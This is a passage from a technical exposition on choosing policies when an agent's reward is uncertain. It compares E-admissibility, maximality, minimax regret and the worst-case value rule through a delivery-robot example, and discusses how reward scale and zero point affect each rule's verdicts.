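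The E-admissibility test takes a policy that the agent might run and checks whether any reward in R makes it optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning uses nearly the same calculation to find rewards that make a demonstrated policy optimal. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* borrows a condition from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, which uses linear inequalities to describe all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Each policy's inequalities define a region, and these regions divide up the reward set. The algorithm plans for one reward, works out the region where the resulting policy stays optimal, then crosses each face of that region and plans again. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies it finds. For the robot's shortlist, the regions are the three ranges of θ where P2, P3 and P1 are best.

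As in inverse reinforcement learning, a constant reward causes a problem because it makes every policy optimal. If R contains one, every policy is E-admissible. This happens whenever a designer limits every entry of r to between −1 and 1 and adds no other evidence. Maximality also permits every policy in this case, because no policy is strictly better than another under a constant reward. The traversal paper avoids the problem by requiring a policy to be strictly better than every other under some reward. This also excludes policies that are only ever tied for best, including every mixture of policies with different visitation frequencies.

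### When mixtures are not available

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning know Walley's theorem in another form. In their setting, a policy has a separate value for each objective, such as speed and gentleness, and the user's weights on the objectives may be unknown. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the Pareto front as the policies that no other policy Pareto dominates, and the convex hull as the policies that are best for some weights. A convex coverage set is a subset of the hull that includes at least one best policy for every choice of weights.

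If θ could be anything from 0 to 1, all six of the robot's policies would be on the Pareto front of the shortlist, but only P1, P2, P3 and P6 would be in the convex hull. Those four would also form a convex coverage set. Hayes and colleagues explain that, when randomising is allowed, mixing the members of such a set can produce a policy for every point on the Pareto front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise shows that, if policies can be randomised, varying the weights finds every weakly Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy beats on every objective at once. If policies must be deterministic, varying the weights can miss some of them.

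There are good reasons to forbid randomising. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines. Levi considers menus that contain every mixture "the exception rather than the rule", whereas Walley thought it reasonable to assume them. Levi adds that if every mixture were always available, no rational agent could face a choice between just two options. Levi's argument is less persuasive for a software agent, which can easily generate a random number, but the agent's owner may still want predictable behaviour.

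An owner might also care about each run separately. Suppose every run earns exactly the values in the robot's table, and the owner values each run by its speed score or its gentleness score, whichever is lower. P5 then gets 2.35 every time. The mixture of P2 and P3 gets 0 when it runs P2 and 2 when it runs P3, an average of 1.60. If the owner instead averaged each score over many runs and then took the lower average, the mixture would get 2.40 and beat P5. Hayes and colleagues distinguish these two ways of applying a non-linear utility function. Neither preference is a weighted sum of r1 and r2, so both lie outside the robot's reward set. The case against P5 therefore depends on the designer being right that the owner's true reward is a weighted sum.

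### Axioms for choosing between the rules

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies the principles that separate the two rules. A choice function takes any finite menu and returns the options it does not reject. De Bock interprets rejecting an option as being sure that something else on the menu is better by some positive amount, without necessarily knowing which option or how much. A choice function that satisfies the conditions derived from this interpretation is called Archimedean. De Bock then considers two further properties:

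- Binary: reject an option only if some single rival would eliminate it in a choice between the two.
- Mixing: if an option would be rejected once mixtures joined the menu, reject it even when they are absent.

An Archimedean choice function is binary exactly when it is maximality for some set of probabilities, and it is mixing exactly when it is E-admissibility for some set. If it has both properties, it maximises expected value under a single distribution. So nobody who keeps more than one distribution can satisfy both properties on every finite menu. This does not conflict with Walley's theorem, because a finite menu need not contain the mixtures of its members.

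These results apply to a bounded polytope of rewards if we treat its corners as the possible states of the world. The axioms must then hold for every pattern of values across the corners, including patterns that no policy in the environment produces. A designer could reasonably accept an axiom for the policies the robot might run but doubt it for imaginary ones.

No rule can satisfy both principles in the case of P5. P5 is permissible when P2 is the only alternative and when P3 is the only alternative, so a binary rule must also permit it when both are available. A mixing rule must reject it then, because the mixture of P2 and P3 would beat it. The binary principle has some appeal, since it seems odd for P5 to be acceptable alongside either rival alone but not alongside both. Levi replies that we should expect this when the evidence leaves options incomparable. An agent that chooses P5 over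 P2 does not commit itself to any particular θ, so this choice implies nothing about its later ones.

Levi's case against maximality uses two bets. The first pays 55 if a hypothesis is true and loses 45 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. The agent can also abstain and get nothing, and any probability for the hypothesis is permissible. Whatever the probability, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least 5, so abstaining is never best. If every payoff in both bets is 10 lower, abstaining is best when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility permits abstaining only with the lower payoffs, while maximality permits it in both cases. Levi concludes that maximality ignores relevant information about the size of the gains and losses.

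This objection is weaker than it looks. If the agent can toss a fair coin between the bets, maximality does distinguish the two cases, because the coin toss has an expected gain of 5 before the change and an expected loss of 5 after it. Without a coin, an agent that takes a bet in the first case may face an expected loss of up to 45, which it could have avoided by abstaining. To forbid abstaining there, Levi needs the further principle that an agent should never choose an option that no permissible valuation ranks best. Levi compares choosing such an option to judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. But an option that is certain not to be best can still be a sensible compromise when the agent doesn't know which option is best.

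### Missing edges and gaps in the reward set

Schervish and colleagues show that Walley's theorem can fail if the set is not closed. Their example has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, which could equally be weights on three base rewards. One option is always worth 0.2, another is worth p₁, and a third, g, is worth 0.2 − (2p₁ − p₂). Every member of the set has p₂ ≤ 2p₁, so g is worth at most 0.2 and reaches that value only on the edge where p₂ = 2p₁. g would tie for best only on the part of this edge where p₁ ≤ 0.2, and the set omits that part, so g is not E-admissible.

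No mixture of the other two options beats g throughout the set, either. The constant option ties with g on the remaining part of the edge, and any mixture that gives weight to the option worth p₁ is worth less than g near the missing part, where p₁ is small. Adding the single missing point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes g E-admissible, whereas maximality permits g with or without that point.

A missing edge like this could arise from combining strict and non-strict answers, such as "A is better than B" and "C is at least as good as D". It should seldom matter in practice, because including the edge changes the reward set by less than anyone could measure. The theorem also holds for open convex sets, which contain none of their boundary, if the menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures. The full set of policies meets this condition in a decision process with finitely many states and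 actions.

Gaps in the set of possible θ values matter more. If the robot knows that θ is either 0.28 or 0.70, E-admissibility rejects P3, while maximality still permits it, as before. Allowing randomised policies changes neither result. For instance, no mixture of P1 and P2 beats P3 at both values, because it would have to run P1 less than about 34% of the time to beat P3 at θ = 0.28 and more than about 94% of the time to beat it at θ = 0.70.

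P3 looks like a good compromise here. It falls short of the best value by 0.60 at θ = 0.28 and by 0.10 at θ = 0.70, while P1 could fall short by 1.76 and P2 by 1.60. Whether E-admissibility permits P3 depends on whether averages of the two candidate rewards belong in the reward set.

Levi requires sets of permissible probabilities to be convex. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006) considers two people, George and Tony, who disagree about probabilities, and recommends that they retreat, at least for the sake of argument, to a position where both judgements are permissible. If they are still looking for common ground, it would be strange to rule out every compromise between their views in advance. There is also a more direct argument for including averages of rewards. A robot that gave the two candidate rewards equal probability would maximise their average, at θ =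 0.49, and choose P3. Excluding averages would forbid P3, even though every agent with that prior would choose it and the evidence does not count against the prior.

Seidenfeld and colleagues argue for allowing gaps in the set of candidates, because averaging can destroy something that all the candidates have in common. Suppose two events are independent and each has probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under another. In the equal average of these distributions, each event has probability 0.5, but both happen with probability 0.34, so they are no longer independent, and learning that one happened raises the probability of the other to 0.68. An agent using the average might pay for information about one event before betting on the other, although that information is worthless under both original distributions. Averaging rewards can cause a similar problem. If the owner cares about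 exactly one of two parcels, an average of the candidate rewards gives some value to both, although each candidate gives value to only one.

The same paper proves that choices made under E-admissibility can reveal any gap in the set. In the example with f, g and h, let h pay 0.5. Then h is best only when the event's probability is exactly 0.5, so E-admissibility permits h if the set contains that probability and rejects it otherwise. Maximality permits h in both cases, as long as the set has members on both sides of 0.5. The paper calls the rule "coherent choice" when the set may have gaps, and notes that it coincides with Levi's E-admissibility when the set is convex.

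Part of the dispute over convexity concerns agents who are uncertain about both probabilities and utilities. Levi acknowledges that if two people differ in both, an agent who keeps exactly the preferences they share cannot also treat every pairing of one person's probabilities with the other's utilities as permissible. This problem does not arise for the robot because it knows the transition probabilities, so a policy with higher value than another under both candidate rewards also has higher value under every average of them.

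The case for including the averages is therefore strong when the robot makes a single choice between policies. The original candidates still matter when new evidence arrives. Suppose the robot starts with θ at either 0.28 or 0.70, and the owner's answer then shows that θ is at least 0.5. Only 0.70 remains, so P1 is the only E-admissible policy on the shortlist. If the designer had replaced the two original values with the whole interval between them, the set would now run from 0.5 to 0.70, and E-admissibility would still permit P3. The designer should apply each new answer to the original candidates first, then add the averages of those that remain.

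## Minimax regret: limiting the loss against the best policy in hindsight

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can all leave the robot with several policies to choose from. Minimax regret usually picks one, by comparing what each policy earns with what the robot could have earned if it had known the true reward from the start.

### From regret to minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier define the rule in three steps. Let f and g be the visitation frequencies of available policies, and let R be the reward set.

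- The regret of f under a reward r is the largest value of r·g over the menu, minus r·f.
- The maximum regret of f is its largest regret over all r in R.
- The minimax regret of R is the smallest maximum regret that any policy on the menu achieves. The rule selects a policy that achieves it.

If the selected policy has maximum regret δ, no other available policy would have given the owner more than δ in additional value, whatever the true reward is. The worst-case value rule instead selects the policy with the largest minimum of r·f over R, which guarantees a minimum value. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because regret penalizes a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same reward.

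Regret here means the expected loss from running one fixed policy. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) points out that in reinforcement learning the word usually means the total loss an agent builds up over many episodes while it learns.

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives an example in which minimax regret and the worst-case value rule pick different options. Option A1 is worth 0 in one state and 20 in another, while option A2 is worth 1 and 10. We can read the states as two candidate rewards. The worst-case value rule picks A2, because its lowest value is 1 and A1's is 0. Minimax regret picks A1, because A1 could fall short of A2 by only 1, while A2 could fall short of A1 by 10. If A2 were worth 19.5 in the second state, minimax regret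 would also pick A2, because its maximum regret would be 0.5, compared with 1 for A1.

### Why the corners are enough

For a fixed policy f, regret is the best achievable value under r minus r·f. The best achievable value is convex in r and r·f is linear, so regret is convex in r. If r is a weighted average of the corners r₁, …, r_K of a polytope, with weights wᵢ, then

regret of f under r ≤ Σ wᵢ (regret of f under rᵢ) ≤ the largest regret of f at any corner.

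So a policy's maximum regret always occurs at a corner. For example, the regret of the delivery robot's policy P5 is 0.53 at θ = 0.28, falls to 0.05 at θ = 0.4 and rises again to 0.45 at θ = 0.70.

The robot's reward set has only two corners. The best policy is worth 2.88 at θ = 0.28 (P2) and 2.80 at θ = 0.70 (P1), which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Regret at θ = 0.28 | Regret at θ = 0.70 | Maximum regret | Lowest value |
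| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| P2 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| P3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| P4 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| P5 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
| P6 | 1.948 | 0.02 | 1.948 | 0.932 |

Minimax regret and the worst-case value rule both pick P5, which is not E-admissible. They agree here largely because the best achievable value is nearly the same at both corners. If it were exactly the same, each policy's maximum regret would be that value minus the policy's lowest value, so the two rules would rank policies identically.

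Gaps in the reward set make no difference to either rule as long as the corners remain. For example, every number in the table would be the same if the only possible values of θ were 0.28 and 0.70.

When regret is applied to sets of rewards instead of sets of probabilities, the comparison needs to be chosen with some care. For sets of probabilities, Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, compare an option with the best one for each outcome, then take the expected shortfall under each distribution in the set. If the six policies were still bets on a coin, each would be compared with the best bet for the side that landed, which pays 4.1 on heads (P6) and 4 on tails (P2). P5's maximum regret would then be 1.72. The robot's problem has no coin flip, so the natural comparison is with the best policy for each θ, which gives P5 a maximum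 regret of 0.53.

### What randomising changes

Suppose the robot can run P2 with probability w and P3 otherwise. Its regret is 0.60(1 − w) at θ = 0.28 and 0.10 + 1.50w at θ = 0.70. Raising w lowers the first and raises the second, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at w = 5/21, where both are about 0.457, below P5's 0.53.

No mixture of the six policies does better. If we weight each policy's regret by 5/7 at θ = 0.28 and 2/7 at θ = 0.70, P2 and P3 both average 0.457, P5 averages 0.507 and the others average more. Every mixture therefore averages at least 0.457, and its maximum regret can't be below its average.

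This mixture is E-admissible, like every mixture of P2 and P3, although P5 is not. Minimax regret always picks an E-admissible policy when the reward set is closed, bounded and convex and every randomised policy is available. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem implies that the minimax regret policy has the smallest average regret for some weighting of the rewards. It is therefore optimal for the mean reward under that weighting (here θ = 0.4), which belongs to the set. Minimax regret and E-admissibility conflict here only because the robot cannot choose mixtures.

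When policies can be mixed, the worst-case value rule selects the earlier mixture of one-fifth P2 and four-fifths P3, which is worth 2.40 at every θ and has a maximum regret of 0.48. The minimax regret mixture uses P2 slightly more often, and its worst-case value is 2.34.

Grand-Clément gives an even simpler example in which maximizing the worst-case value requires randomizing. A single state has two actions, one earning 1 at every step and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0, while choosing each with probability 1/2 guarantees an average of 1/2 per step.

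*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies minimax regret to treatment decisions when the data give only a lower and an upper limit on a treatment's effect. If both limits have the same sign, the rule is to treat everyone or no one. If they have opposite signs, the rule is to treat at random, with a probability that balances the regret from treating wrongly against the regret from failing to treat. If randomising is forbidden, the rule is to treat when the limits have a positive sum. The same method applies to a choice between P1 and P2 alone. P1's lead over P2 ranges from −1.76 to 1.60. The sum of these limits is negative, so a robot that can't randomise runs P2, with a maximum regret of 1.60. A robot that can randomise runs P1 about 48% of the time, which reduces the maximum regret to 0.84.

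### Finding the policy

For a short list of candidate rewards, minimax regret is easy to compute. Ordinary planning finds the best value under each candidate, and a single linear program then finds the visitation frequencies f that

minimise δ, subject to (best value under rᵢ) − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every i.

A polytope can have too many corners for this. Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, which adds corners to the program only as they turn out to matter:

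1. Start with a few pairs, each consisting of a reward and the best policy under it.
2. Solve the master problem, the linear program above restricted to the listed pairs. Its δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because the list may omit rewards that would do more damage.
3. Solve the subproblem, which searches the whole reward set for the reward and rival policy that give the master's f its greatest regret. This regret is an upper bound, because f is available and never does worse.
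4. If the bounds are equal, f is a minimax regret policy. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list and go back to step 2.

For the robot, we can start with θ = 0.28 and its best policy, P2. The master problem selects P2, with a lower bound of zero. The subproblem finds that P2 has its largest regret at θ = 0.70, where P1 beats it by 1.60. With both pairs on the list, the master problem selects a mixture of P2 and P3, with a bound of 0.457. The subproblem finds no reward under which the mixture's regret exceeds 0.457, so the algorithm stops.

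The subproblem is the hard part. Convexity guarantees that the greatest regret is at a corner, but it also means that a search can stop at a corner with higher regret than its neighbours and miss the worst one. The worst-case value rule doesn't have this difficulty because finding the lowest value of a fixed policy is an ordinary linear program. Regan and Boutilier's mixed integer program describes the rival's choices with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. Allowing those variables to take fractional values makes the program linear and much faster to solve. It still returns a reward from the set, but perhaps not the worst one, so the algorithm may stop with a policy whose maximum regret is higher than it appears.

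Working backwards through the task state by state, as ordinary planning can, would be faster. Regan and Boutilier reject this because an imagined opponent who chooses the worst reward could then choose a different one at each stage, although the owner has only one reward function. Rigter and colleagues do develop a state-by-state recursion for regret, which they state is exact when the uncertain parameters for each action vary independently.

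That cannot be right for randomised policies. A counterexample is a single choice between two actions, each worth 0 or 1 independently of the other. A coin toss between them has a maximum regret of 1/2, which occurs when one is worth 1 and the other 0. In the recursion, the opponent sets the rewards after seeing which action the coin selected, so the coin toss appears to have a regret of 1, the same as always taking one action. For dependent parameters, Rigter and colleagues let the opponent change the model only every n steps. A larger n gives a better approximation but takes longer to compute.

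### From ten states to five hundred

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier ran their main tests on random problems with ten states and five actions, and concluded that the exact method was feasible only for small problems. The faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. It took less than three seconds per computation on a computing-resource allocation problem with 90 states and ten actions, quick enough to help choose the next question to ask a user.

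*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* replaces the mixed integer program with one linear program for each policy that is best under some reward. This works well if such policies are few or easy to find, but random problems with 64 states, five actions and a reward with four components had about 10,700 of them on average. An approximate version of the traversal collected about 840 in 33 seconds, enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 1%. The earlier method had not reached that accuracy when the researchers stopped it after 20 minutes. The paper cites a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that the exact problem is NP-hard, so some instances will probably always take too long to solve exactly.

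Much recent work requires deterministic policies and allows the transition probabilities to be uncertain too, which makes the problem harder. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies deterministic policies in processes that never return to an earlier state. It shows that minimising maximum regret is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ and is as hard as any problem in that class, even when the uncertain parameters for each action vary separately. Computer scientists believe that some problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than any in NP.

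*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) presents KAPS, an algorithm that searches for the deterministic policy with the lowest maximum regret over a finite list of possible models. KAPS fixes or forbids one action at a time and discards any partial policy that already has too much regret. Given five minutes per problem, it proved its policy optimal on nine of 13 problems, while an older exact method did so on three.

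Only one of their six kinds of problem, machine maintenance, has uncertainty in the rewards alone. The machine wears out in the same way in every model, but there are 18 possible combinations of repair and replacement costs. On a maintenance problem with 501 states, KAPS took nine seconds to find a policy and prove it optimal. The older method found an equally good policy but was still far from proving it optimal after five minutes.

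If the owner of the machine accepted a randomised policy, ordinary planning for each of the 18 cost combinations and one linear program would solve this problem without a special search. The maximum regret would be the same or lower. Lutz and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness uses models with different transitions, so it doesn't show how hard the maintenance problem is.

They mainly study a setting where the true model becomes known just before the agent starts, but there is time to prepare only a few policies. Preparing two policies instead of one removed much of the regret in most of their problems, and all of it in two. If the owner could state θ at the last moment, having both P2 and P3 ready would likewise reduce the robot's maximum regret, to 0.10.

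Checking the corners is no longer enough in this setting. At each corner, either P1 or P2 has no regret, but at θ = 0.5 each falls short of P3 by 0.50. Lutz and colleagues avoid the problem by listing every possible model.

### When an unchosen policy changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third that the agent doesn't choose. Suppose P2 becomes unavailable. The best policy at θ = 0.28 is then P5, which is worth 2.35, whereas P2 was worth 2.88. P5's maximum regret falls from 0.53 to 0.45, but P3's falls from 0.60 to 0.10, so the choice changes from P5 to P3 even though neither policy's value has changed under any reward.

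This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing other options should not change how an agent ranks two options. It also violates the related principle that an option permissible on one menu should remain permissible on any smaller menu that contains it. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington philosophy problem set, calls this second principle Chernoff's condition or Sen's α. The worst-case value rule satisfies both principles because a policy's lowest value does not depend on the other options.

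Even when all mixtures are allowed, adding a policy that is never run can change the minimax-regret choice. For example, adding a policy P7 worth 3.88 at θ = 0.28 and −2.20 at θ = 0.70 raises the best achievable value at θ = 0.28 by 1. The minimax-regret mixture assigns P7 zero probability, but because of this higher best value, the probability of running P2 rises from 5/21 to 15/21.

Menu dependence can also lead an agent to abandon a plan it chose at the start, because its menu shrinks as it acts, and can make its choices between pairs of policies form a cycle when the reward set has three or more corners.

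The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection about irrelevant alternatives in 1954. Leonard Savage, one of the first to propose minimax regret, had defended the rule against the worst-case value rule in 1951. Slides from cemmap, a British econometrics research centre, quote Savage calling the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" and saying that it can make any amount of relevant evidence useless. Savage did not think minimax regret had this fault. But Regan and Boutilier note that he did not endorse minimax regret, and his 1954 axioms lead to maximising expected utility.

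An example from Halpern and Leung shows what Savage had in mind. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one or ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. The robot can also open the box and look, which subtracts 4,999 from the final value, and then do whichever is better. Under the worst-case value rule, the robot goes back without looking. It would do so even if looking subtracted only 1, because looking could leave it with −1. Under minimax regret, the robot looks, because looking has a regret of 4,999 either way, while continuing and going back each have a maximum regret of 10,000. It would look as long as doing so subtracted less than 5,000, the maximum regret from tossing a coin between continuing and going back.

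### What each rule gives up

John Milnor characterised both rules by axioms in 1954, and Puppe and Schlag extended the results to cases where different states allow different payoffs. When the reward is only known to lie in a set, the corners of the set correspond to the states.

Both rules satisfy six common axioms. They rank all the options on a menu consistently, and an option that is better than another in every state ranks higher. Relabelling options or states doesn't affect the ranking, nor does splitting a state into two identical states. Slight changes in payoffs don't cause abrupt changes in the ranking. If two options rank equally, an even mixture of them ranks at least as high.

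Two further axioms then determine each rule, provided that the ranges of payoffs in different states overlap. The worst-case value rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives in full. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker version, under which adding an option cannot change the ranking of the others unless it is better than all of them in some state. The robot can therefore drop P3, P4 or P6 from the shortlist without changing the ranking of the others, since none of the three is best at a corner. Removing P1 or P2 could change the ranking, because each is best at one corner. Before computing regret, a designer can also safely remove policies that maximality rejects.

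In return, minimax regret satisfies a stronger principle, that risks the agent cannot influence should not affect its choice. Suppose the owner takes control of half of all runs, and those runs are worth 2 at θ = 0.28 and 1 at θ = 0.70 whatever policy the robot has. Every regret is halved, so P5 still has the smallest maximum regret. Under the worst-case value rule, the choice moves from P5 to P3, whose lowest average value is now 1.85, against 1.675 for P5. Yet the runs the owner controls seem irrelevant to what the robot should do in the others. The worst-case value rule satisfies this principle only when the unavoidable payoff is the same in every state.

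*A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a good statistical rule should have. None of the usual rules has all eight, but an iterated form of minimax regret does when the decision problem meets certain conditions.

Menu dependence disappears if the agent has a single probability distribution over rewards and minimises expected regret, because this ranks policies the same way as maximising expected value. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity, meaning that it has no single distribution.

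Halpern and Leung propose a rule between these extremes. They give each distribution in the set a weight from 0 to 1, based on how well it predicted the evidence so far, and multiply its regrets by that weight. If rewards were weighted the same way, a doubtful answer from the owner could reduce a reward's influence without excluding that reward. But the weighted regret may not be convex in the reward, so checking the corners might no longer be enough.

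### Is an unavailable policy really irrelevant?

Defenders of minimax regret reply that the owner's loss depends on which policies were available, just as whether a buyer overpaid depends on the price of rival products. When P2 is available, a robot that runs P3 at θ = 0.28 earns the owner 0.60 less than P2 would have. If P2's gripper is broken, no choice could have earned the owner that extra 0.60.

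This reply explains why the regrets change, but it is less convincing about the switch between P3 and P5. P5 is better than P3 by 0.07 at θ = 0.28 and worse by 0.35 at θ = 0.70. When P2 is available, both have their largest regret at θ = 0.28, so the rule ranks P5 above P3, giving up a possible 0.35 to gain a possible 0.07. An owner who wants the tightest limit on the loss should accept that trade, but the reply gives no reason for it to an owner who only wants to know which of the two policies is better.

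The reply also assumes that the menu contains the policies the agent could really have followed. In a full decision process, the environment determines which policies are possible, but an engineer may have left P2 off a shortlist only to save time. One remedy is to choose from the shortlist but measure regret against the best policy in the whole process. Lutz and colleagues similarly choose a small set of policies but compare them with the unrestricted optimum for each model, whereas *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* compares a policy only with others in the permitted class.

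With a fixed benchmark of this kind, deleting P2 from the shortlist leaves P5's maximum regret at 0.53 and P3's at 0.60, so P5 is still the choice. The independence of irrelevant alternatives then holds for every shortlist. However, some of the regret may come from policies the robot was never allowed to run, so regret can no longer be fully defended as a measure of avoidable loss.

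## Units and zero points: when are two rewards comparable?

Minimax regret compares losses under different rewards. This makes sense only if a unit of value means the same thing under each reward, and most evidence about rewards doesn't determine the unit. It usually doesn't determine the zero point either, which matters for interval dominance and the worst-case value rule.

### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

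In a process that never ends, three changes to a reward function leave the ranking of policies as it was:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c. This multiplies every policy's value by c.
- Adding a constant k to every reward raises every policy's value by k/(1−γ), because a policy's discounted visitation frequencies always sum to 1/(1−γ). If γ is 0.9, an extra 1 at every step adds 10.
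- Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Shaping is harmless because the added terms cancel along any path. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) one step later, and the two cancel once the loss is discounted. Only the negative of the starting state's potential remains, and no policy can change that. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a designer gives a kitchen a potential of 10 and the corridor where the robot starts a potential of 0. The robot earns a bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen, then loses 1 on every step it spends there. If it stays forever, the discounted losses total 9 and cancel the bonus, so the kitchen is no more attractive than before. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which every state has the same potential, as *Relative Value Learning* (2026)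 notes.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies, so designers can add hints that speed up learning. The guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems revise the extra reward during training. Designers also need to take care when the agent can end the task, because a bonus for every step then favours policies that take longer. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in states where the task ends, which rules out adding a constant.

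Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a converse. If two rewards rank all policies in the same order, then scaling and shaping turn one into the other. (When a reward can depend on the next state, there is one more harmless change: moving reward between possible next states while keeping its average the same.) The values under two such rewards satisfy

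new value = c × old value + b,

with the same c and b for every policy. The ranking therefore determines a reward's values except for their unit and zero point, much as with a temperature scale.

### What the evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited amounts of each kind of evidence could reveal about the reward. Demonstrations by an optimal expert reveal less than almost any other source, since they are consistent with any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal, even if it reorders the other policies. Error-free comparisons of trajectories do not necessarily reveal more than demonstrations, because they give only an order, which may not be enough to identify the best policy when outcomes are partly random. Choices between lotteries over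 trajectories leave open only scaling, shaping and the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

Comparisons that contain mistakes can be more informative than perfect ones. If people confuse two trajectories more often when their values are close, the error rate indicates how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues show that such noisy comparisons determine the reward's unit, and that comparing trajectory fragments of different lengths, including empty ones, also determines its zero point. But this relies on knowing the exact form of the noise. For example, if an expert chooses actions with probabilities that depend on β times their advantage in value, doubling the reward and halving β gives the same behaviour.

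Recent work on demonstrations finds much the same ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to very general state and action spaces, for experts who balance reward against randomness in a known way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that identifying the reward more precisely requires either restricting its form or normalising it, which means selecting one of the equivalent rewards by convention. For preference comparisons, *UBP2* (2026) treats the learned reward as a proxy for the true reward because the comparisons do not determine the true reward's scale.

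The delivery robot's reward set contains a convention of this kind. The owner's two answers established only that the weight on speed is between 7/18 and 7/3 times the weight on gentleness. The designer made the two weights, θ and 1−θ, add up to 1. Nothing the owner said supports that choice over, say, fixing the weight on gentleness at 1.

### Which verdicts depend on the scale?

Suppose we replace each candidate reward with an equivalent one, using a separate c and b for each. The difference between two policies' values under each reward is then multiplied by that reward's c, and b cancels.

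Maximality depends only on the sign of that difference, so its verdict stays the same. E-admissibility depends only on which policy is best under each reward, so its verdict stays the same too. This holds even if the designer adds the averages of the candidates after rescaling them. With weights wᵢ,

Σ wᵢcᵢrᵢ = C × Σ (wᵢcᵢ/C) rᵢ, where C = Σ wᵢcᵢ.

The right side is a positive multiple of a weighted average of the original rewards. Rescaling therefore changes the weights that produce each average, but the rewards in the set still lie on the same rays, where a ray is a reward and all its positive multiples.

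Regret is a difference between two values under the same reward, so the shift b cancels but the scale c does not. Interval dominance and the worst-case value rule compare values under different rewards, so both b and c matter.

| Rule | Shift each reward separately | Rescale each reward separately | What must be comparable between rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximality | Same verdict | Same verdict | Nothing |
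| E-admissibility | Same verdict | Same verdict | Nothing |
| Minimax regret | Same verdict | Verdict can change | Differences in value |
| Interval dominance | Verdict can change | Verdict can change | Values themselves |
| Worst-case value rule | Verdict can change | Verdict can change | Values themselves |

Changing every reward by the same c and the same b never changes a verdict.

Suppose the robot's reward set is the segment between the reward at θ = 0.28 and twice the reward at θ = 0.70. The doubling raises P5's regret at θ = 0.70 from 0.45 to 0.90. P3's rises only from 0.10 to 0.20, so its maximum regret is still the 0.60 at θ = 0.28. Minimax regret therefore switches from P5 to P3. If, instead of doubling the reward at θ = 0.70, we add 10 to every policy's value there, all the regrets stay the same. But every policy's highest value is now at least 11.20, while the largest of the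 policies' lowest values is P2's 2.88. Interval dominance then rules out no policies, and the worst-case value rule switches from P5 to P2.

Different ways of fixing the weights have similar effects. We divide every value at θ by 1−θ to set the weight on gentleness to 1, or by θ to set the weight on speed to 1.

| Convention | Interval dominance rejects | Minimax regret picks | Worst-case value rule picks |
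| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights sum to 1 | P4 | P5 | P5 |
| The weight on gentleness is 1 | Nothing | P3 | P2 |
| The weight on speed is 1 | P6 | P5 | P1 |

All three rows describe the same two answers from the owner. In every row, maximality rejects P4 and P6, and E-admissibility permits P1, P2 and P3.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* normalises the weights in two ways, making either the weights or their squares sum to 1. The paper treats these as equivalent. That is correct for ranking outcomes under one set of weights but not quite correct for regret, because the second makes an evenly balanced reward 41% larger relative to one that puts all its weight on a single goal. The robot's two end rewards are almost equally lopsided, so switching between the normalisations would change their relative size by only about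 1%.

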